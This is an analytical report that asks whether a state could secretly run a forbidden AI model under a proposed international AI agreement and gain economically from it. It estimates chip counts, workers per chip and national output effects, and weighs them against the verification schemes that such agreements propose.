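# Could a secretly run AI model give a country an economic advantage without being found?

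## The question, the quantities and the argument

International agreements to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are so far only proposals. Under most of them, states would promise to restrict the training or use of the most capable AI models and would let other states check that they complied. A state could cheat by secretly training, keeping or running a forbidden model, called a covert model. The model would add to the country's output only when it did work, which requires computer chips to run it. The economic value of cheating therefore depends on how many chips the work would need, how many the state could hide, and whether the work would reveal the violation even if the chips stayed hidden.

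### What an agreement would restrict

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to postpone superintelligent AI, possibly for decades, has published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Its main limits are in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent in other chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000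 in 2025. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, but existing models could keep running.

Other proposals cover the running of models as well as their training. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants an international agency to oversee both, with the power to lower the limit on computation as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found thresholds in four, two of which cap the speed of computation, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, so those caps equal roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s (own arithmetic). A cap on speed can limit a cluster of chips whether it trains a model or runs one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research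 organization RAND, give examples of possible rules, including a halt to the large-scale deployment of any model that poses unmanageable security risks. Under Plan A, summarized in *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would move almost all chips to licensed data centers, which each side's auditors could inspect.

What counts as cheating depends on what the rules limit. If they limit only training, a state may run an old model as much as it likes, provided the chips are in monitored buildings. If they also limit use, running the same model at scale is itself a breach. Under the MIRI draft, a secret stock of more than 16 chips would be a violation regardless of what ran on it.

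*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification broadly as any process that lets the members of an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. States care about verification because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a state that holds back while its rival does not may end up at a strategic disadvantage. Most proposals put the checks on chips. Developing or deploying a model requires data, algorithms and computing hardware, and the hardware is the easiest to control because it is a physical asset. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracking chips along their supply chain from the factory onward, because they doubt that inspectors could reliably find secret data centers after the fact. This is plausible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost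 all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

### Training, inference and copying

During training, chips process enormous amounts of text and other data to adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model. Someone gives it a request, and the chips use the weights to compute an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A training run ends, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and its cost rises with the amount of work the model does.

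Estimates for OpenAI show how quickly inference can use more computation than training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, needed between 100 billion and 600 billion FLOP per token. It counted two operations for each weight used to produce a token. Epoch AI also estimated that the chips OpenAI used for inference could perform around 10^25 FLOP a day, ten times the training limit in the MIRI draft. A state that trained a model just above that limit and ran it on OpenAI's scale would use more computation for inference in the first three hours than for the whole training run (own arithmetic).

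Inference was already a large part of the industry's computing by then. Epoch AI estimated that it used about 44% of OpenAI's chips, with research and training using the rest. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes a wider shift in spending from training toward inference and ongoing research.

Training also requires much more communication between chips than inference does. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights, so they need fast links between them. Inference passes little more than text in and out. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference for verification. They would put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside, so that the groups could answer requests but could not efficiently join in a large training run. The same difference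 could help a violator, who could spread inference over many small sites far more easily than training.

A state with a stolen model can duplicate the file at almost no cost, but it needs chips to get any work out of the copies. A trillion weights at one byte each make a file of one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so running the model would take thirteen H100s just to hold the weights (own arithmetic). The 16 chips that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites could hold about one such model. Once the chips have loaded the weights, they can serve many requests side by side, and "a running copy" is most usefully defined as one of these parallel streams of work. The streams share the weights in memory, but each takes up part of the chips' time.

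### How a state could come to hold a covert model

Perhaps the simplest way to obtain a secret model is to keep a copy of one that a state or one of its companies trained lawfully before the agreement banned it. Scher and colleagues recognize this problem and argue that governments should stop before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm through inference alone. They write that if such a model already exists, controls on training are no longer enough, and controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

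A country could also reach the same position by stealing a model's weights. The weights of a leading model are among the most valuable secrets of the company that made it, and Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep them from ever leaving the data center. They suggest this because monitoring inference requires knowing about every running copy, and a copy outside the data center may be running anywhere.

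A state might also train the model in secret, the route that most writers on verification worry about. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that a large training run is fairly visible because it needs power, cooling and thousands of connected chips. A violator could spread the run across many sites, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret, though MIRI is here defending the enforceability of its own draft. The Plan A team, which has modeled covert projects, instead reports differing intuitions among its members and substantial uncertainty in *Additional research for Plan A*.

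Daley notes that if a regime catches a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied, other states find out too late to prevent it. The violator can then store the file for years, and other states can hope to detect only its use.

### Counting chips and workers

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a chip that is three times as fast counts as three. The unit is cruder for inference than for training. Epoch AI notes that when a model works with very long texts, memory speed often limits how fast it runs, and a chip with twice the arithmetic speed may then produce much less than twice the output.

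A declared data center is one that a state reports under the agreement and opens to monitoring. The covert fleet is all the undeclared AI chips that the state could use to run a covert model, at one site or at many. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls such chips "dark compute". Chips can go missing from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 despite American export controls. Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden, since many may be working in ordinary commercial data centers. Failing to report a facility also differs from actively concealing it, in which case the state disguises the building, its power supply or its purpose.

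The natural way to measure a covert fleet is as a share of the world compute stock, meaning all AI chips in existence, counted in H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the amount of new computing capacity the industry adds is doubling every nine months, so a fleet that makes up a significant share of the stock one year may make up only a small share a few years later.

Cognitive labor is paid work that a person could do at a computer and whose output is information or decisions. It includes programming, bookkeeping, legal drafting and most administration, but not nursing or bricklaying. A digital worker is the amount of AI activity that does as much as one full-time human on tasks the AI can perform. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, but added that this did not mean the company could do the jobs of 7 million people, because most jobs include tasks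 that the models cannot yet do. Workers per chip is the number of digital workers that one H100-equivalent can sustain, and it links labor to hardware. It is very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI runs from 400,000 to around 300 million digital workers on roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents.

### What would count as an economic advantage

A national economic advantage is a gain in a country's output that is large enough to matter to a state. The gain is measured against both what the country would otherwise have produced and what its rivals produce.

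A one-time rise in output differs from faster growth. Suppose an economy grows at 2% a year. If a covert model makes output 1% higher and growth then returns to 2%, the country will be 1% richer than it would otherwise have been, both ten and twenty years later. If the model raises growth to 3% a year, the country will be about 1% ahead after one year, 10% ahead after ten and more than 21% ahead after twenty (own arithmetic). A fleet of constant size doing a constant amount of ordinary work gives the one-time rise, while faster growth needs something that keeps increasing. The usual argument that AI could speed up growth, as Epoch AI puts it, is that companies can double their chips each year, while nobody can double the human population that fast. A violator would have to keep adding hidden chips, get more work out of each one, or use the model to make discoveries that raise everyone else's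 productivity.

An absolute gain is also different from a lead over rivals. Most proposals leave the permitted models running, so rivals would be using AI too, and the advantage is only what the covert model adds beyond those models. Even a real lead can take a long time to change anything. A country with two-thirds of its rival's output that grew at 3% a year while the rival grew at 2% would need more than forty years to catch up (own arithmetic). Daley allows that a big enough lead in frontier AI might be durable and decisive. If so, a state might accept risks for it that it would never accept for a few tenths of a percent of output.

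To give "large enough" a definite meaning, the comparison uses three test levels. They are working choices and come from no published source.

| Test level | What it means | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1% higher | A one-time rise, kept up as long as the model runs | A modest gain, yet worth $300 billion a year to an economy of $30 trillion |
| Growth one percentage point a year faster | For example 3% in place of 2%, year after year | Small at first, but it compounds into a lead |
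| 30% of cognitive labor automated | AI does 30% of the work that people would otherwise do at computers | A transformation of the economy |

The 30% level measures work done, while the other two measure output. If AI did that work, the rise in output would depend on what the displaced people did next and on whether the rest of the economy could keep up. But the 30% level is the most direct of the three for estimating how large a fleet would be needed. In a country with 100 million people in cognitive jobs (a round number for illustration), it means the work of 30 million digital workers.

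### The argument that secrecy and economic use exclude each other

The case against a profitable secret model has four premises.

1. **A large gain needs many digital workers at once.** National economies employ tens or hundreds of millions of people, and a few thousand extra workers, however good, would disappear in the total. *What would defeat it:* a small number of copies producing something of very large value, such as an invention that the whole economy could then use.
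2. **That many digital workers need a fleet of a certain size.** The size is the number of digital workers divided by workers per chip, so a million of them would take 100,000 H100-equivalents at ten per chip and a million H100-equivalents at one per chip. *What would defeat it:* software so efficient that a small fleet could carry the whole workforce.
3. **A state cannot hide a fleet of that size.** Chips leave records when companies make and sell them, and large data centers draw a lot of power and need conspicuous cooling. *What would defeat it:* concealment good enough for a large site, many small sites that each look ordinary, or secret work on chips in declared data centers.
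4. **Even if the chips stayed hidden, the work would show.** Output on a national scale reaches customers, company accounts and trade figures, and many people have to handle it on the way. *What would defeat it:* a way to pass the work off as the product of human staff or of permitted AI.

If the premises hold, a state can use a covert model to enrich itself or keep it secret, but cannot do both.

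The argument from hardware works only if premises 1, 2 and 3 are all true. Premise 4 adds a second way of being caught, which would remain even if inspectors never found a chip. A successful violator would therefore need at least one of the first three premises to be false, and would also have to avoid being caught in the way premise 4 describes. Better software would help only with hiding the hardware, because the violator would need fewer chips but would still produce the same amount of work. Running a few copies that made one valuable discovery would weaken both arguments, because there would be fewer chips to find and less work to notice.

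The answer may also differ between the test levels. A country might be able to hide a 1% rise in output but not the automation of 30% of its cognitive labor. In their research on verification, Baker and colleagues consider only AI work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and they say their methods may miss smaller deployments of a powerful model.

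## How much human work one AI chip can do

AI companies rarely publish both how much work their models complete and how many chips they use to do it, so figures for workers per chip rely on a chain of estimates. In October 2025, Epoch AI published an unusually explicit chain of estimates for OpenAI's chips and GPT-5.

### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI estimated from reports in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total, with a 90% interval of 800,000 to 1.4 million. The 44% used for inference is about 480,000.

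An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in eight-bit arithmetic, the precision Epoch AI assumed for inference on that chip. If 480,000 of them ran at full speed all day, they would perform about 8 × 10^25 operations (own arithmetic). Real services run their chips at much less than full speed. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI achieved between 5% and 30% of it, based partly on its estimates for two openly available models. Epoch AI's figure of around 10^25 operations a day is roughly 12% of the full-speed total.

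At 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, the chips could produce between 17 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI separately estimated output from usage, projecting from earlier counts that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus another 25% for customers who connect their own software to the model, OpenAI would be producing 20 trillion tokens a day. A mixture of the two estimates has a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day, so the figure for OpenAI is at least plausible.

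### From tokens to workers

It is much harder to say how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI tried two conversions and combined them.

One way to convert tokens into human work is to count a token of text as equal to a token of human thought. If people think at about 380 words a minute, they think about 180,000 words in an eight-hour day, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

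The other conversion starts from finished tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, so an eight-hour workday of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens equal a day's work by 2.4 million to 24 million people. The tokens for an hour's work cost $1 to $10 at OpenAI's prices, while an hour of a software engineer's time might cost $50 to $100.

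The conversion from tasks is more useful for judging a covert fleet because it counts work that somebody could use. The number of tokens that corresponds to a given amount of human thinking varies by task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but on METR's tasks it used between three and thirty times the 240,000 tokens equated with a human day.

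The combined median is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is near the middle of the range from METR's tasks alone, so the thinking-speed conversion probably affects mainly the upper end. These figures are hypothetical because they would apply only if every token went into work of this kind, and OpenAI actually uses many of its tokens for casual chat.

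Dividing by 480,000 chips gives a central estimate of about 15 workers per chip, with a range of about 0.8 to 600 (own arithmetic). The range is slightly too wide because the division treats the number of chips as fixed, although part of Epoch AI's uncertainty is about that number. A million digital workers would need about 67,000 H100-equivalents at the central estimate, 1.2 million at the low end of the range and fewer than 2,000 at the high end.

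These values are for chips that run around the clock. In 24 hours, one chip does as much work as 15 people do in an eight-hour day, which is equivalent to five people working at any given moment. Chips also run through weekends and holidays, so compared with people who work 250 days a year, the central value would be about 22 (own arithmetic). The lower figure of 15 is safer to use because chips are also idle during repairs and when there is no work for them.

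### Other ways to count

Some earlier estimates divide a stock of computing power by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day could run about 100,000 brains, or 0.2 per chip. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers is 70 times as large, although Epoch AI describes the gap as around 500 times, which would require 50 million workers. Part of the gap comes from the units, because the brains would run 24 hours a day. Counting each brain as three workers on eight-hour days gives 0.6 workers per chip, and Epoch AI's figure is about 23 times as large (own arithmetic). More fundamentally, the method relies on very uncertain estimates of the brain's computing power, and a model does not have to match a brain's operations to match its output.

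In *Compute as People*, Milkweed compares the price of AI work with the price of renting a chip. In METR's study, tokens that cost about $80 did work that took people about 13 hours, so an hour of expert labor cost around $6 in tokens. Renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud service cost about twice that per hour. Milkweed concludes that an H100 can do an hour of expert labor in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had in use at the end of 2024 would then supply 8 million hours of work every hour, which Milkweed compares with a billion human knowledge workers. The comparison treats the humans as if they also worked day and night. In Epoch AI's unit, the same rate gives six workers per chip (own arithmetic).

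Both prices behind this figure include profit, and correcting for that moves the figure in opposite directions. The token price includes profit, so $6 of tokens takes less than $6 of chip time. *AI Value Capture*, a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), puts Anthropic's gross margin on inference at over 70%. At that margin, the chip time costs less than $1.80, and the number of workers per chip more than triples. But Amazon's rental price also includes profit. If a state got its chips at half that price, the same $6 would represent twice as much chip time, which would halve the number of workers per chip.

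*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which supports the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, bases its estimate on how fast chips can read their memory. It projects that in early 2027 a leading company would use 400,000 H100-equivalents to run 300,000 copies of a model. Each copy would produce 230 tokens a second, about 20 times the speed of human thought. At 0.75 copies per chip, each chip would do the thinking of 15 people at any moment, or 45 eight-hour workdays every 24 hours (own arithmetic).

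That estimate looks optimistic. Dean assumes a model with 10 trillion weights. Producing tokens at that rate would take about 86% of the chips' peak speed, even in four-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than eight-bit (own calculation). At 30%, the top of Epoch AI's range for real services, the 45 workdays would fall to about 16.

The table puts all of these estimates into the same units, per H100-equivalent.

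| Estimate | What it starts from | People's work at one moment | Workdays in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain comparison | 10^15 operations per second for a brain | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Milkweed | Price of tokens on METR's tasks | 2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday | 1.7 to 17 | 5 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, combined median | Both of its conversions | 5 | 15 |
| Dean, early 2027 | Memory speed of future chips | 15 | 45 |
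| Epoch AI, thinking speed | 240,000 tokens per workday | 55 | 165 |

Three of these estimates lie close to Epoch AI's median, but they are not fully independent. Milkweed and Epoch AI both rely on METR's software tasks, and Dean was forecasting chips and models that did not yet exist.

### What depends on the chips and the software

The 5% to 30% range for utilization alone changes the number of workers per chip by a factor of six. Chips run below their peak speed because they have to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token they generate, which leaves their arithmetic units idle during the fetch. Processing many requests together helps because one fetch serves all of them. A company running a public chatbot can do this only to a limited extent, because users expect answers within seconds and the company needs spare chips for busy hours. A state with a long queue of office work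 could let jobs wait until chips were free, so a covert fleet might use each chip more fully than OpenAI did.

Software makes an even larger difference. Nishball and colleagues report tests in which an Nvidia B300 chip running DeepSeek-R1 processed about 1,000 tokens a second without three recent software techniques, 8,000 with two of them and 14,000 with all three. They also compared hardware generations, using the best setup for each. A chip in Nvidia's GB300 rack processed 17 times as many tokens as an H100, or 32 times as many with four-bit arithmetic, which the H100 has no built-in support for. In arithmetic speed, a chip of that generation counts as only about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the new racks do between 7 and 13 times as much inference per H100-equivalent (own arithmetic). A violator with a few racks of new, closely linked chips would do far better than the central value suggests,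 and one with old H100s scattered over many sites would do worse.

The high value of 600 would require the speed measured in the same tests and few tokens per workday. At 14,000 tokens a second, a B300 processes 1.2 billion tokens a day, or about 480 million per H100-equivalent, compared with about 40 million implied by Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI. If a workday took only 800,000 tokens, one H100-equivalent could do the work of 600 people (own arithmetic). But the tests used DeepSeek-R1, which is weaker than GPT-5 and could hardly do the same tasks with as few tokens as GPT-5 needs at its best. They also kept the chips fully loaded with short texts, of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out.

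Longer texts use more memory because, for each copy of the model, the chips store intermediate results for every token so far instead of computing them again. Dean gives the example of an imagined 2027 inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of fast memory. The weights of the 10-trillion-weight model take up 5 terabytes, and 11 terabytes are available for the stored results. That is enough for 440 copies working on 20,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a long report. Only 44 copies would fit if each were working on 200,000 tokens, as an agent might when reading a large program or a legal file (own arithmetic).

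Running each copy faster reduces the total work the chips can do. In the same example, a thousand of the chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The slow copies together produce 20 million tokens a second, almost fifteen times as many as the 1.35 million from the fast ones (own arithmetic). A state would run many slow copies to get as much routine work done as possible, but would accept much less total work from the same chips if it needed a hard problem solved quickly.

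Newer models may also use more weights per token than GPT-5. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-5 uses 50 billion to 300 billion. A speculative forum post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, uses figures of 400 billion and 650 billion for Anthropic's recent Opus models. These would need between 1.3 and 2.2 times as many operations per token as the top of Epoch AI's range (own arithmetic). But a model that uses more weights per token does not always need more chips for a given job. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus, but the gap in cost per task is much smaller because Mythos solves the same problem with fewer tokens.

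### Why long tasks use so many tokens

A chatbot answers a question, while an agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), agents use on average 3,500 times as many tokens on programming tasks as a model uses to answer a coding problem in a single round, and most of the cost comes from the text the agents read.

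An agent's total reading grows quickly because the model rereads the whole record at each step. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final record is 200,000 tokens long, but the agent has read about 10 million. With twice as many steps, it would have read about 40 million (own arithmetic). Storing earlier results saves the chips most of the repeated computation, so providers charge less for rereading. Nishball and colleagues report that agents at their firm read about 300 tokens for every token they write, that more than 90% of the tokens read are already in storage, and that these stored tokens cost $0.50 per million, compared with $25 per million for newly written ones.

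The number of tokens in a workday therefore depends heavily on which tokens one counts. Milkweed cites results from RE-Bench, a set of difficult AI research tasks, on which agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 500,000 in each eight-hour run. A run cost about $123, compared with about $1,855 for the human experts. If the agents did as much as the experts, and OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens had the same mix of reading and writing, OpenAI's chips could support about 640,000 digital workers, or 1.3 per chip. If all 19 trillion were newly written tokens, the same chips could support 38 million of the same agents, or about 80 per chip (own arithmetic).

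Agents also spend tokens on checking their work. In *Tokenomics* (2026), researchers at Concordia University in Montreal followed a team of GPT-5 agents through 30 software projects, from design to documentation. Automated code review took 59.4% of the tokens on average. The agents used about two and a half times as many tokens as they would have without the review (own arithmetic), though their programs would presumably have been worse without it.

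Failed attempts also use chip time. If an agent succeeds half the time and somebody can recognize the failures without any extra time or effort, each finished task takes two attempts on average, so the number of workers per chip falls by half. Longer attempts won't necessarily help, since *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that token use varied widely and that using more tokens did not lead to more success.

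Usually, though, somebody has to check the results. Suppose a person needs one hour to check what a digital worker does in a day. One checker could then handle eight digital workers in an eight-hour day, and the 30 million digital workers in the earlier example of 30% automation would need 3.75 million full-time checkers (own arithmetic). Adding chips would not reduce that number, but better models might if people came to trust their work enough to check only samples.

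### Agents at work in 2026

Since Epoch AI made its estimate, companies have begun to use agents all day, and some have published figures. Raw token counts are a poor measure of work. According to SemiAnalysis, Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days in the first half of 2026. At 240,000 tokens per workday, that would equal more than 8 million additional workers (own arithmetic), about four times the staff of the world's largest employer. Some employees were competing for places in an internal ranking and had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens.

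Nishball and colleagues give figures for their own firm that are easier to relate to results. Each employee uses just under 5 billion tokens a month, or around 240 million per working day. Nearly all of these are tokens the agents read, and they write only about 800,000 a day per employee (own arithmetic). The firm's analysts say that tasks that once took tens of hours now take a few dollars' worth of tokens. If that means $5 for 20 hours of work, then at the firm's average price of $0.99 per million tokens, a day's work takes about 2 million tokens, well within the range from METR's tasks (own arithmetic). The firm is an enthusiastic customer, and it probably chose its best examples.

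OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. By mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reads OpenAI's chart as showing about $50 in April and $150 in June. He guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

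These figures give a rough estimate of the cost of an agent-workday. If a tenth of the researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another four-tenths use at least $600, the average is at least $940. Divided by 3.1 agent-workdays, that is at least $300 per agent-workday. At the rental price that Milkweed used, $300 pays for one H100 for about a day, so one chip would sustain only about one agent (own arithmetic). If OpenAI's prices include a large profit, the true number of agents per chip could be several times higher. Even so, frontier research seems to take far more computing per agent than METR's software tasks did a year earlier.

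An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, in which an agent may do more or less than a person would. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI found that researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes.

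Anthropic's agents run on a similar scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's monitoring system analyzed more than a billion of their decisions that month, or roughly 360 per agent every eight hours (own arithmetic). At that rate, the effort needed to review the record matters a great deal. The 30,000 figure can't be converted into human workers per chip without knowing how many chips the agents used and how much work they finished.

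Most of this evidence falls between about 1 and 50 workers per chip, with demanding research near the bottom of that range and well-defined tasks that a computer can check higher up. The low value of 0.8 is therefore a realistic possibility for difficult work. The high value of 600 would require a small model, excellent software and tasks that need very few tokens, so it suits translation or sorting documents much better than engineering. The central value of 15 remains reasonable for routine computer work, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of five either way.

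### Which tasks the figures cover

METR's tasks have clear instructions and are mostly scored automatically. Much of an ordinary job isn't like that, so estimates based on these tasks cover only the part of a job that the AI can do. If a model can do 60% of an accountant's work, a state can add chips until that 60% costs almost nothing, but it will still need the accountant for the rest.

The range of feasible tasks is growing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites METR's finding that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take people at least 16 hours. But a model that can do long tasks can't necessarily do a whole job. According to Mint, Anthropic found in August that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work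 fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. These results come from a company with unusually good access to the model, in a field where AI is especially strong.

A state that aimed to automate 30% of its cognitive labor would therefore first need a model capable of doing that much of the work. Each chip would also do the work of fewer people as the state automated harder tasks, because the tasks a model can only just manage tend to need the longest reasoning, the most attempts and the most checking. A chip that could do the work of 15 bookkeepers might do the work of only one or two design engineers.

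## How much AI workers would add to a national economy

Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI is seven million digital workers. That many would add modestly to the American workforce and barely noticeably to China's, but they would outnumber all the workers in Singapore. The value of a secret AI workforce therefore depends on the size of the country's economy and on how much of its work AI can do.

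### How many people do cognitive work

In October 2026, 163.6 million people were employed in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). No official category matches cognitive labor, so its size can only be estimated indirectly. About 73.8 million people worked in management, professional and related jobs, and another 16.2 million worked in office and administrative support. Together these groups make up 55% of employment (own arithmetic), but this measure is too broad because the professional group includes nurses and schoolteachers.

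A narrower measure counts only jobs that people could do entirely from home. *Rapid detection of fast innovation under the pressure of COVID-19* (2021) cites studies that put these at 30–35% of American jobs, which by this report's calculation would now be 49–57 million. The measure excludes people who work mostly at a computer but also have to meet clients or visit a site.

Counting tasks instead of jobs avoids this problem. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used two language models to rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks by how much of each task an AI agent could do with the technology of October 2026. It then weighted the ratings by employment in 146 countries. In high-income countries, 48.7% of employment was in tasks that an agent could do at least in part. For the United States, that share would equal the work of about 80 million people (own calculation).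 The ratings agreed closely with those of a person who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. But the paper is a preprint, and it uses task descriptions from an American database for other countries too.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that only 2.5% of working time worldwide went to tasks an agent could finish without help. In the rest of the delegable work, a person still had to do an essential step or correct the result, so the 80 million are not people AI could replace today.

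China had 725 million employed people at the end of 2025, 475 million of them in urban areas, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The delegable share for middle-income countries is 31.0%, which would be 225 million Chinese workers (own arithmetic). The home-working measure gives only 73 million to 145 million, because the studies put the share in developing countries at 10–20% at most. That share is low partly because many homes there lack a computer or broadband, which is weak evidence of how many people use a computer at the office.

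Singapore is the example of a small rich state. It had 4.14 million employed people in June 2026, including about 324,000 migrant domestic workers, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Labour Market Advance Release Second Quarter 2026* (2026). The ministry's *Labour Force in Singapore 2025* reports that 64.2% of employed residents had professional, managerial, executive or technical jobs. The share for the whole country must be lower, because "residents" covers only citizens and permanent residents, and many migrants work in construction, factories and private homes. At the average share for high-income countries, Singapore would have 2 million cognitive workers (own arithmetic).

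The table puts these figures together. The working figures use the delegable shares, and everything below the first row is the report's own arithmetic.

| | United States | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in work | 163.6 million | 725 million | 4.14 million |
| Range for cognitive labor | 49–90 million | 73–225 million | 2.0–2.7 million |
| Working figure | 80 million | 225 million | 2.0 million |
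| 30% of the working figure | 24 million | 67 million | 600,000 |

### The simplest estimate

Growth accounting splits a change in output into the parts due to labor, capital and productivity. Its usual formula is Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, where Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is labor and A is productivity. The exponent 0.6 is labor's share of national income, a common round figure for rich countries. For small changes, each 1% increase in labor raises output by 0.6%.

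Seven million digital workers would add 4.3% to the American workforce. Multiplying that by 0.6 gives a 2.6% increase in output, or about $770 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy (own arithmetic). This would be a one-time increase, but well above the test level of 1%.

The calculation uses labor's share of income to estimate how strongly output responds to labor. This works because employers in a competitive market pay workers roughly what an additional worker would add to output. The result does not depend much on the exact share. With a share of 0.5, the gain would be 2.1%.

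This calculation holds capital fixed, so digital and human workers share the same buildings, machines and vehicles, and 4.3% more labor adds less than 4.3% to output. Companies would probably invest more over the years, and if capital also grew by 4.3%, output would rise by the full 4.3%. However, the calculation doesn't subtract the cost of chips, electricity or data centers.

The estimate also treats a digital worker as an average worker, equally good at accounting, surgery and plumbing. No AI is equally good at every job, so the next part of the argument considers AI that can do only some of the work. In one respect the assumption is too cautious, because cognitive jobs pay more than average. If the digital workers did jobs that paid 50% more, and there were too few of them to lower that pay, they would add 3.9% instead of 2.6% (own arithmetic).

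Finally, everyone who had a job before must still have one. If each digital worker replaced a person who never found other work, the country would produce the same as before with fewer people working. Output rises only when displaced people produce something else or when companies use the AI to do additional work.

By the same formula, raising output by 1% would take about 2.7 million digital workers in the United States, 12 million in China and 69,000 in Singapore. To grow one percentage point faster every year, the United States would need about 2.7 million in the first year and 29 million after ten years, if nothing else about the economy changed (own arithmetic).

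A small state would therefore need a much smaller fleet for the same percentage gain. The formula becomes unreliable, however, when the digital workforce is large compared with the human one. It implies that 7 million digital workers would raise Singapore's output by 81%, but the country could hardly find enough useful computer work for them without many more customers, factories and ships.

### When the other tasks hold output back

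Suppose an insurance company needs one hour of computer work and one hour of on-site inspection to settle a claim. It has 50 office workers and 50 inspectors, who each work eight hours a day, so it settles 400 claims a day. An AI then takes over all the computer work. If the office workers can retrain as inspectors, the company will settle 800 claims a day, and adding more AI workers won't raise that number. If they can't retrain, it will still settle 400. The company saves 50 salaries, but the country gains only if those 50 people find other work.

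Tasks are complements when each is worth less without the other. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an early 2025 essay in Inference Magazine, gives the example of cotton. If a packaging machine is already running at its limit, automating weaving saves resources but cannot increase the output of packaged cloth.

A whole economy is more flexible than one production line because customers can buy more of whatever becomes cheap and companies can reorganize their work. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1, each kind of work keeps the same share of spending as one kind becomes more plentiful. If it is below 1, the plentiful kind receives a shrinking share, and the scarce kinds limit output.

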